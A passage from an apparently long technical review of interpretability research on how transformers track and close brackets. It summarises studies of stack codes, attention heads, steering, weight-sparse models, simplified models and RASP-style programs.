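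That is a good result for an explanation with four variables, but those variables take up many dimensions. The stack code changes from layer to layer, so the combined space includes stack-code directions from several neighbouring layers and has between 70 and 190 dimensions, depending on the component. A narrower version with 38 dimensions preserved only 0.449.

Principal component analysis, which requires no hypothesis, did better than both. It finds the directions along which a component's output varies most, whatever they represent. Keeping 128 of these directions for each MLP and 64 for each head scored 0.903, so a score of 0.763 isn't strong evidence that the four variables are the right ones. The removal tests are more convincing because they target particular directions.

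A more demanding test would replace the stack code from one string with the code from another. If the explanation is right, a model that reads `([{}` but receives the stack code of `[(` should predict `)`.

### What attention and probes show in a larger model

L14H1 shows how little one might learn from attention patterns here. Removing the closer directions from its output lowers accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, about as much as removing them from the output of the L11 MLP, which makes up a whole stage. Yet L14H1 attends most to the matching opener in only 17.6% of cases and gives it an average weight of 0.18, whereas the lookup heads of Sharma and colleagues put at least 0.98 on the stack top. A researcher searching Pythia-1B's heatmaps for stack-like heads would probably miss L14H1.

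Ji and colleagues then tested how the head finds the opener in the cases where it succeeds. This Pythia model encodes position by rotating 64 of the 256 coordinates in each query and key. When they computed attention from the unrotated coordinates alone, the highest weight still fell on the matching opener in 15.3% of cases. With the rotated coordinates alone, this dropped to 0.04%. They also replaced the opener's key with the key of a different type of opener at the same position in another string, and the average weight fell from 0.18 to 0.06.

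So the head's attention depends mainly on content. That content could be bracket type or depth, since two openers in different strings may differ in depth as well as type, and this swap doesn't separate the two.

The probe results also need caution, because finding depth in a trained model doesn't show that training put it there. On strings with two bracket types, a linear probe could predict depth from the untrained model, whose weights are random, with an R² of 0.864. An untrained head probably attends almost evenly, and an even average over openers and closers contains the depth divided by the position, as in the hand-built constructions.

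The distance to the most recent unmatched opener is different. Its R² was 0.034 in the untrained model, 0.558 after 2,000 training steps and 0.684 at the end, so the model learned to represent it. (With four bracket types the contrast is weaker, with values of 0.226, 0.637 and 0.589.)

The small models with decodable but unused variables suggest that a model can learn a variable without using it to choose the closing bracket. Ji and colleagues partly addressed this by ablating 27 early components one at a time and refitting the distance probe. In the final model, components that mattered more for the probe also tended to matter more for the logit difference, but the correlation was only 0.45.

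### First-layer heads that hide each other's effects

Ablating the eight first-layer heads one at a time would have been badly misleading for much of training. The table compares the drop in logit difference from zeroing all eight at once with the sum of the drops from zeroing each alone.

| Training step | All eight together | Sum of single ablations |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 1.38 | −0.08 |
| 32,000 | 2.80 | 0.08 |
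| 64,000 | 2.79 | 0.70 |
| 143,000 (final) | 1.56 | 1.33 |

At step 32,000, the intact model's logit difference was 3.55. Ablating any one of the heads barely changed it, but ablating them all together removed almost four fifths of it. Cancellation between helpful and harmful heads can't explain this, because the absolute values of the single-head effects sum to only 0.46. The redundancy among the heads had mostly gone by the end of training, although the intact model's logit difference was almost the same, at 3.54.

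Here too, the effect of removing the heads depends on what replaces their output. In a separate test on the final model, zeroing all eight heads lowered the logit difference by 1.78, about half its value. Replacing each head's output with its average at that position lowered it by only 0.14. On these strings, the rest of the model depends mostly on the heads producing a typical output and little on what they pass on about the particular string. This weakens the claim that the heads' role in the first stage is to mix in information from earlier tokens.

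Other roles moved between heads during training. Among three heads in layer 7, L7H4 contributed the most on strings with two bracket types at step 1,000, L7H5 at step 3,000 and L7H2 at the end. Removing L7H4 or L7H5 from the final model slightly improves the logit difference, although both are on the list of heads that read the required type.

### From bracket strings to ordinary text

The circuit was found in one model, using synthetic strings that look very little like its training data. The model's accuracy on these strings is modest, mainly because it often opens another bracket instead of closing one, and opening another is legal at 89% of the scored positions. It chooses the wrong closing bracket at only 6% of the scored positions.

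Ji and colleagues repeated the removals on brackets in natural text, where the intact model closes 83.6% correctly. Accuracy fell to 58.2% without the stack code and to 76.8% without the closer directions. On synthetic strings of the same length, it fell from 60.1% to 20.9% and 34.1%, respectively. So the stack code fitted on synthetic strings also matters in natural text, though less, perhaps because the surrounding words contain other clues. The natural sample is small, with 177 closing brackets.

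### Two heads with the same attention pattern

Program code poses a related problem. After `print(str(1`, a model has to close two round brackets. Many models have a single token for `))`, so they have to choose the token with the right number of brackets.

Miller, Rai and Yao (2025), in *Mechanistic Understanding of Language Models in Syntactic Code Completion*, studied bracket closing in CodeLlama-7b, a 32-layer model trained on code. They wrote 168 prompts that needed two, three or four closing brackets. The model got every prompt that needed two or four right, but only 76.2% of those that needed three. All the prompts it failed had nine to eleven opening brackets, while those that needed four closing brackets had at most eight opening ones. The model therefore probably did worse on three than on four because some of those prompts had more brackets to count.

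To find the layer where the answer appears, they used the logit lens, which applies the model's final matrix to the residual stream after each layer. For prompts that needed two closers, the right token typically became the top prediction at layer 25. For prompts that needed three or four, this happened only in the last layers.

Two heads stood out, L30H0 and L27H24. Both attend mainly to the name of a function whose bracket is still open, and their attention patterns look alike on all three kinds of prompt. But L30H0 promotes the correct number of closing brackets, while L27H24 always promotes `))`, which helps when the answer is two and hurts when it is three or four.

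This is a real case of what the worked examples with value vectors showed in principle. Judging by the heatmaps, both heads appear to track open brackets, but only one turns this into the right answer. Miller and colleagues noticed the difference because they also looked at what each head writes. They didn't ablate or patch either head, so their study doesn't establish how much the model's answer depends on these heads.

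### How Rai and colleagues measured votes

Rai and colleagues extended this work to seven models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters: four sizes of GPT-2, Llama2-7b, CodeLlama-7b and Pythia-6.9b. Their prompts contain a comment such as `#print the string 454` followed by a line like `print(str(str(454`. The model must produce one to four closing brackets as a single token.

They measured only what attention heads and individual MLP neurons contribute directly to the logits at the last position. They multiplied each component's output by the final matrix to get a score for every token, and counted the component as correct if the right closing token scored at least as high as the other three closing tokens. They also recorded which tokens each component promotes, counting every token whose score was at least half of the component's highest.

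Suppose a head gives `)`, `))`, `)))` and `))))` scores of 1, 3, 4 and 2, with no other token above 4. If the answer is `)))`, the head's vote is correct. But the head also promotes `))` and `))))`, so it is not very selective.

Rai and colleagues say that a component implements a sound mechanism if at least 70% of its votes are correct for each of two or more numbers of closers. One number would not be enough, because prompts that need the same number of closers differ only in the three-digit number they contain and all have the same answer. A head that always votes for `))`, like L27H24, would score 100% on the prompts whose answer is `))` without counting anything.

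Sound components are rare by this standard. Of CodeLlama-7b's 1,024 heads, 27 were accurate for one of the four numbers of closers, six for two and one for all four. That one head, L30H0, was right almost every time, while the whole model averaged 96% accuracy. Most components were neither selective nor consistent, and even the best tended to promote wrong tokens along with the right one. The model predicts the right token when the components' combined contributions favour it.

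Across all inputs, an MLP neuron can rank at most two of the four closing tokens first, because it writes one fixed vector multiplied by a number that depends on the input. Changing the sign of this number reverses the order of the tokens, while changing only its size leaves the order the same. One neuron in CodeLlama-7b ranks two tokens first by taking negative values when the answer is `)` and positive values when it is `))))`, although the positive values also promote `)))`.

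### Strengthening the reliable heads

If some heads are reliable but other components outweigh them, amplifying the reliable heads' outputs should correct the errors. Rai and colleagues do this with a method called RASteer. It ranks components first by how many different counts of closing brackets they handle accurately, and then by how well they promote the right token without promoting wrong ones. It then multiplies the outputs of the top-ranked components by a factor between 1.1 and 2. It uses the same components and factor for every prompt, since in practice nobody would know the right number of brackets in advance.

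All the models were already almost perfect with one and two closers. The table gives accuracy with three and four, before and after strengthening up to 60 heads.

| Model | Sound heads | Three closers, before | Four closers, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 1 of 144 | 49% | 0% | about 100% on three, little gain on four |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2 of 384 | 93% | 0% | about 100% on both |
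| GPT-2 Large | 4 of 720 | 88% | 0% | about 100% on both |
| GPT-2 XL | 4 of 1,200 | 0% | 0% | about 100% on both |
| Llama2-7b | 2 of 1,024 | 100% | 1% | about 100% on both |
| CodeLlama-7b | 7 of 1,024 | 98% | 87% | about 100% on both |
| Pythia-6.9b | 4 of 1,024 | 100% | 83% | about 100% on both |

Larger models needed fewer heads. In GPT-2 XL, strengthening five heads raised accuracy with three closing brackets from 0% to 100%, while strengthening 60 neurons had no effect. Rai and colleagues couldn't explain the failure in GPT-2 Small, whose heads looked about as accurate and selective as those of GPT-2 Medium.

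The rise from 0% to 100% is less dramatic than it sounds because all prompts with four closers are nearly identical. The model in effect makes one decision 150 times, so a small change in the logits can reverse all 150 results at once. Rai and colleagues acknowledge that synthetic data may have exaggerated the benefit.

It's also uncertain whether the sound heads account for all of the improvement. Strengthening five heads was enough for GPT-2 XL, CodeLlama-7b and Pythia-6.9b, and by the ranking rule at least four of the five were sound in each model, which fits the explanation. Llama2-7b needed ten, but it has only two sound heads. The other eight were each accurate for only one number of closers, and strengthening heads that always favour `))))` could also have improved accuracy on four closers. Silencing the unreliable components would be a more direct test of whether they cause the errors.

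To check for side effects, Rai and colleagues strengthened the top 20 heads and ran three of the models on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. CodeLlama-7b's score fell from 30.48% to 29.87%, while Pythia-6.9b's rose from 10.36% to 10.97% and Llama2-7b's rose from 11.58% to 17.07%. These changes amount to one problem each for CodeLlama-7b and Pythia-6.9b, and nine for Llama2-7b. The same method also improved arithmetic in some cases, with the largest gain in multiplication for Pythia-6.9b, from 14.4% to 34.7%.

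### Causal importance is a poor guide to steering

Rai and colleagues compared their ranking with one based on activation patching. Strengthening the heads that patching ranked highest worked about as well as strengthening their own top-ranked heads in models with over a billion parameters, but failed in most of the smaller ones.

An experiment on GPT-2 Medium suggests the reason is that a head can be necessary for the task and still be harmful when amplified. Strengthening the ten heads that RASteer ranked highest brought accuracy with four closing brackets to about 100%. When five heads that patching had found at earlier positions were strengthened as well, accuracy fell to 4%. Those five heads affect the answer only through later components, and doubling their signal can easily disrupt components that were trained on its usual size.

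The heads were redundant here too. In Pythia-6.9b, strengthening either of two non-overlapping sets of four heads raised accuracy to about 100%, so one set's success doesn't show that it is the mechanism the model uses to close brackets.

### Do the tasks explain the difference?

The two studies used different tasks, which could well be why one found a stack code and the other didn't. Ji and colleagues used up to four bracket types, so their model had to track which bracket opened last. Rai and colleagues used prompts with one bracket type and no closed pairs, so their model only had to count up to four openers and didn't need a stack.

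But the methods would have produced different accounts anyway. The voting analysis covers only the last step, where components write into the logits. L30H0 has to find a function whose bracket is still open, presumably using information from earlier layers, which the analysis leaves out. The circuit in Pythia-1B also ends in something like a vote, in which fifteen components write evidence about the closer and three of them favour wrong closers on average. Someone who applied the voting analysis to Pythia-1B might well have reported many components of uneven quality and never looked for a stack.

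The studies are therefore compatible on the whole. Together they describe staged computation in the early and middle layers and a noisy sum at the end. They may differ on what causes mistakes. Rai and colleagues blame interference from unreliable components. Pythia-1B has some interference, but it seems minor, because removing the opposing signal from any one of the last three MLPs gains less than three points, and most errors are opening brackets.

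Running both analyses on one model and both tasks would help separate the effect of the task from that of the method. Pythia-1B and Pythia-6.9b are closely enough related for this, since they belong to the same family. The counting step missing from the votes has been easier to trace in a model built for that purpose. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) follows the choice between `]` and `]]` from the opening brackets to the answer.

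## Do simplified or sparse models give a better account?

Tracing a computation through a pretrained model is hard partly because each component is connected to many others. Some researchers therefore change the model first, either by training it under constraints that keep it readable or by replacing part of a trained model with something simpler. The resulting mechanism can be short enough to write out in full, but it may differ from the one an ordinary transformer uses.

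### Training with very few weights

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Leo Gao, Achyuta Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-2-style transformers in which nearly all weights are zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the share of weights kept during the first half of training, and the sparsest models ended with about one nonzero weight in a thousand. Each neuron can read from and write to only a few channels (single numbers in the residual stream), which discourages the model from spreading one concept across many channels.

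The training data was synthetic Python code, and the tests were 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. In the bracket task, the model has to close a flat list such as `[1, 2` with `]` and a nested list such as `[[1, 2` with `]]`.

To find the circuit for a task, Gao and colleagues attach an on/off switch to every node (each neuron, attention channel, and read from or write to a residual channel). A node that is off is fixed at its average value over the training data. They then train the switches to keep both the task loss and the number of active nodes low. The settings are the same for every prompt and position. The target loss is 0.15, the loss from always giving the right answer a probability of 86%. When they compared a sparse and a dense model that predicted ordinary code equally well, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller on average.

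### Counting brackets by averaging

Gao and colleagues spent about a day interpreting each of three circuits by hand. They are "reasonably confident" that the bracket circuit works as follows, with layers numbered from zero.

1. The embedding of `[` writes to three residual channels, which mark the token as an opening bracket.
2. Head 125 in layer 2 adds these channels into a single value. Its queries are almost zero and its keys are constant, so it averages the value evenly over all tokens so far. It writes the average to another channel, number 1249.
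3. Head 80 in layer 4 uses this average as its query. If the average is high enough, the head writes a signal that favours `]]`.

The third step needs a threshold, which an attention sink provides. The sink is a learned constant that joins the attention scores in the softmax but has no value vector, so any weight it receives adds nothing to the head's output. If the sink's score is 5 and ten tokens each score 0, the tokens together get 6% of the weight and the head outputs almost nothing. If each token scores 8, they get 99.5%.

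The average depends on both the context length and the number of brackets. The table uses made-up numbers and a threshold of 0.15.

| Context | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | `]`, correct |
| Nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | `]]`, correct |
| Flat list after a comment with three unmatched `[` | 4 | 20 | 0.20 | `]]`, wrong |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | `]`, wrong |

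The first layer in Yao and colleagues' construction also averages over the context, but later steps remove the effect of length. Gao and colleagues' circuit has no such correction and, as they describe it, no term for closing brackets. Its average is the share of opening brackets in the context, although they call it "nesting depth". This share is enough to separate the flat and nested lists in their task.

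In a trained model, head 125 counts using nearly uniform attention, which Wen and colleagues showed was possible in theory.

### Testing the circuit

The last two rows of the table are predictions, and Gao and colleagues confirmed both. A code comment with unmatched opening brackets made the model close a flat list with `]]`, and a very long nested list made it predict `]`. They ran the long-list test on the whole model, not just the pruned circuit, and the errors closely followed the activation of channel 1249. This is strong evidence for the explanation, since few people who didn't know about the averaging would expect a long list to cause this error.

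They also tested the circuits by ablation. Setting every node outside a circuit to its average preserves performance on the task, since the pruning method selects for this. Removing only the circuit's nodes severely damages performance. They report this second result for the set of tasks as a whole, so it doesn't show how much the bracket task depends on its circuit.

The size of the bracket circuit depends on which parts are counted. The simplified diagram has seven nodes and four edges, where an edge is one nonzero weight. The six channels in the written description have 283 connections to the rest of the network. The description leaves out 11 attention channels in layer 3 and 48 neurons in the last MLP, which have another 1,217 connections.

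Gao and colleagues removed these parts by hand because they appeared redundant. For example, layer 3 also writes to channel 1249, and its output closely tracks that of layer 2. Replacing layer 3's contribution with a linear function of layer 2's raised the loss on ordinary code by 0.0007, compared with 0.004 for setting it to zero. A similar replacement for the last MLP also avoided about four fifths of the increase in loss. They then deleted both parts and scaled up the remaining signals to compensate, so the small diagram shows the main route through an edited model.

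Gao and colleagues say that their circuits are not fully faithful by the standards of causal scrubbing. In early experiments, replacing supposedly irrelevant nodes with values from random inputs was a much harder test to pass than replacing them with averages. They defend averages by arguing that an unrealistic value should hurt performance much more often than it helps, so it is unlikely to make a circuit look better than it is. They also prefer ablation to activation patching for finding circuits, because patching misses components that handle what the two prompts being compared have in common.

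### Do dense models count in the same way?

A model with 99.9% of its weights removed may have learned a different method from an ordinary one. Gao and colleagues address this concern partly by comparing the models' behaviour. Similarly capable dense models also fail on long nested lists, and the tokens that are hard for sparse models tend to be hard for dense ones, with a correlation about as strong as that between two dense models trained from different random seeds.

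This is weak evidence of a shared mechanism, because a head that looks up the stack top could also become less reliable on long lists, where its attention is spread over more tokens. Unmatched brackets in a comment would be a better test of whether a model uses counting or lookup, at least if the lookup could distinguish comments from code. But Gao and colleagues report the transfer to dense models only for long lists.

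Their more direct answer is to train a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two before every attention and MLP sublayer. In some training runs, the dense model computes up to some layer, a bridge translates its activations, and the sparse model finishes the computation. Other runs start in the sparse model and finish in the dense one. Either way, the final predictions have to match the original dense model's.

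Researchers can then translate a change to one readable channel in the sparse model into a change in the dense model. Gao and colleagues tried this with a string that opened with a double quote. They shifted the sparse channel for quote type towards its single-quote value, and the translated change sharply raised the dense model's probability of closing the string with a single quote. A similar test on ending lines of code with a colon had a smaller effect. They call these results preliminary, and neither test involves brackets. As with subspace patching, steering the dense model through these directions doesn't show that it normally uses them.

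Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, so Gao and colleagues don't expect to interpret the largest models this way. They suggest studying small sparse models for mechanisms that may recur in large ones, or training bridged models on one narrow but important task. A later review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), still describes keeping sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights as a challenge.

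*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, but that this isn't true of dense models such as Pythia-70m. This doesn't conflict with Wen and colleagues' theorem about single matrices, but it suggests that sparse models are easier to interpret because of their sparse training, and that this advantage won't carry over to dense weights. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) examines whether sparsity affects the conclusions researchers draw. It trains the same eight-layer design at five sparsity levels, from fully dense to 90% zeros, with three seeds at each level.

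### Simplifying a trained attention head

Another approach is to start from an ordinary trained model and simplify one part of it. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, did this with two-layer, one-head transformers trained on Dyck-(20, 10). These models resemble Yao and colleagues' construction. The researchers simplified the second-layer head, which looks up the stack top, in three ways:

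- **Dimension reduction.** They collected the head's queries and keys on 1,000 training strings and used singular value decomposition to find the few directions that capture most of them. They then discarded everything outside those directions before computing attention.
- **Clustering.** They sorted the queries and the keys into groups and replaced each vector with the centre of the nearest group.
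- **One-hot attention.** They gave all the weight to the highest-scoring position. This requires no sample of data.

They compared each simplified model with the original on strings whose pattern of openers and closers had appeared in training with other bracket types, on strings with new patterns, and on strings with deeper nesting.

| Test strings | Accuracy of the original | Agreement with four dimensions kept | Agreement with one-hot attention |
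|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar patterns | 100% | nearly 100% | high |
| New patterns | nearly 100% | clearly lower | high |
| Deeper nesting | about 75% | clearly lower | lower |

On familiar patterns, four dimensions seem to explain the head's attention almost completely. On new patterns, the original model still closes nearly every bracket correctly, but the simplified model often disagrees with it. Clustering has the same problem. A researcher who checked the simplified model only on familiar strings would wrongly predict that the original model fails on new ones.

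Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the simplified vectors keep coarse features, such as whether a depth is odd or even, and lose finer distinctions. Suppose a head could distinguish only odd depths from even ones. After `([]`, where the depth is 1, the latest opener at an odd depth is `(`, which is the stack top. After `([{}]`, the depth is again 1, but the latest opener at an odd depth is `{`, at depth 3, so the head would choose the wrong bracket. The original model makes similar errors, often attending to a bracket two levels too deep or too shallow.

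When it keeps eight dimensions, the simplified model makes many of the same mistakes as the original at depths within the training range. But at depths 11 and 12, just beyond that range, it does badly in cases where the original succeeds. Fitting the simplification on more varied strings might help, but dimension reduction would still discard a feature the model depends on if that feature accounts for little of the variation between vectors.

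One-hot attention errs in the other direction, since it is slightly more accurate than the original model on deeper strings. The original head sometimes gives its highest weight to the right opener but too much weight to other tokens, and the model then predicts the wrong closer. Moving all the weight to the top position corrects the mistake, so the simplified model can't explain why the original makes it. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues point out that the full attention pattern may still explain the mistake, because it shows the misplaced weight. A measure that records only the most attended token, like Ebrahimi and colleagues' compatibility score, would miss that weight.

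They found similar gaps in four-layer models trained to predict the next character of Java functions. When they simplified the heads one at a time, agreement with the original model was lower on other programming languages than on Java, and the gap was larger for closing brackets than for spaces or keywords. More deeply nested Java code showed no clear gap, perhaps because the surrounding code offers other clues about the bracket type.

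### Writing the program first

*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduces RASP, a small programming language for writing algorithms with operations that correspond to parts of a transformer. An attention head is described by two operations: *select* marks which positions each position reads from, and *aggregate* averages the values found there. Operations on a single position correspond to the MLP. Counting a program's operations gives an upper limit on the layers and heads that its task needs.

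The bracket task here is to label every prefix as balanced, incomplete or invalid. With one bracket type, the RASP program is 13 lines long and counts openers and closers. With several types, it takes about 30 lines and finds each closer's partner by numbering the brackets at each depth, where a closer has the same depth as its opener. Take `([]{})`:

| Token | `(` | `[` | `]` | `{` | `}` | `)` |
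|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth of the pair | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Number at that depth | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 |

The partner of `}` is the opener with the same depth and the previous number, which is `{`. The program then checks that the types match. This takes four layers, or three with an extra operation that selects the latest opener at the right depth.

Weiss and colleagues trained ordinary transformers of the predicted sizes. The best models labelled 99.67% of tokens correctly with one bracket type and 99.85% with two. But removing a layer reduced average accuracy only from 99.3% to 96.9% with one type and from 99.7% to 98.8% with two, so smaller models could find reasonably good solutions that didn't follow the programs. They also compared the trained models' attention with the programs' attention on eight tasks. They recorded a full match only for counting how often each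 token occurs, not for either bracket task.

Weiss and colleagues also trained models on three other tasks with a penalty for any difference between a model's attention weights and those in the corresponding RASP program. All three models learned patterns similar to the prescribed ones and reached at least 99% accuracy. Weiss and colleagues did not try this with brackets. The experiment shows that a transformer can learn to attend as the program does, but it gives no reason to think that one would do so without the penalty. The penalty also doesn't constrain the values or MLPs, so a model with matching attention patterns may not run the rest of the program.

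A short program can still be useful for predicting what transformers learn. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) notes that transformers tend to handle new input lengths better on tasks with short RASP programs, and suggests that a sufficiently small model could plausibly find such a program sometimes. It predicts that large models will begin with a chaotic mixture of many computations, so they may not easily learn a short program even when one exists.

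### Learning the program from data

In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) train a restricted transformer that can be converted exactly into Python code. Its residual stream consists of named variables, each with its own slot. A standard head reads one variable as its query, one as its key and one as its value. A table assigns one key value to each query value. The head attends to the nearest position with the matching key and writes the value from that position to a new slot. Other heads can count matches. Each MLP is a lookup table with two inputs.

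Gradient descent can't adjust such all-or-nothing choices directly, so the model learns a probability for each option and samples from these probabilities during training. The sampling gradually becomes less random. After training, the researchers keep the most probable options and translate them into code.

They used the same bracket task as Weiss and colleagues, with strings of at most 16 tokens.

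| Bracket types | Tokens labelled correctly | Lines of code | Lines after automatic shortening |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 99.30% | 9,975 | 892 |
| Two | 99.09% | 5,406 | 733 |

The program for two bracket types may still make an error in up to about one string in seven. The programs are also far longer than the handwritten ones, and at least part of what they do is a simple local check. In the program for two types, one head copies the previous token to each position. An MLP then detects when a closer of the wrong type directly follows an opener, as in `(}` and `{)`, and a second-layer head passes the result to later positions. This check can't detect the error in `({}}`, where the mismatched brackets aren't adjacent, so other parts of the program must handle such cases.

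The models did equally well without any counting heads, with 99.43% and 99.17% accuracy, although Friedman, Wettig and Chen consider counting the most natural way to solve the task. Strings of up to 16 tokens may be short enough for a collection of special rules to work. Performance fell on longer inputs for most of the tasks the researchers tried.

They attribute the main difficulty to training, which for many tasks fails to find a perfect program even though one can be written within their restrictions. For string reversal, training could complete the program when they set the attention heads by hand, but usually did much worse when it had to learn even one part of the attention. They acknowledge that the code of the learned programs can be complicated and unintuitive, and suggest reading it as a collection of separate functions that each contribute evidence.

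Friedman, Wettig and Chen set out to design a more readable model, not to extract rules from an existing one, and they don't claim that ordinary transformers run these programs. The code is faithful to the restricted transformer by construction, because both perform the same steps. The standard transformers they trained for comparison were more accurate on most tasks, and the code gives no direct evidence of how those models work.
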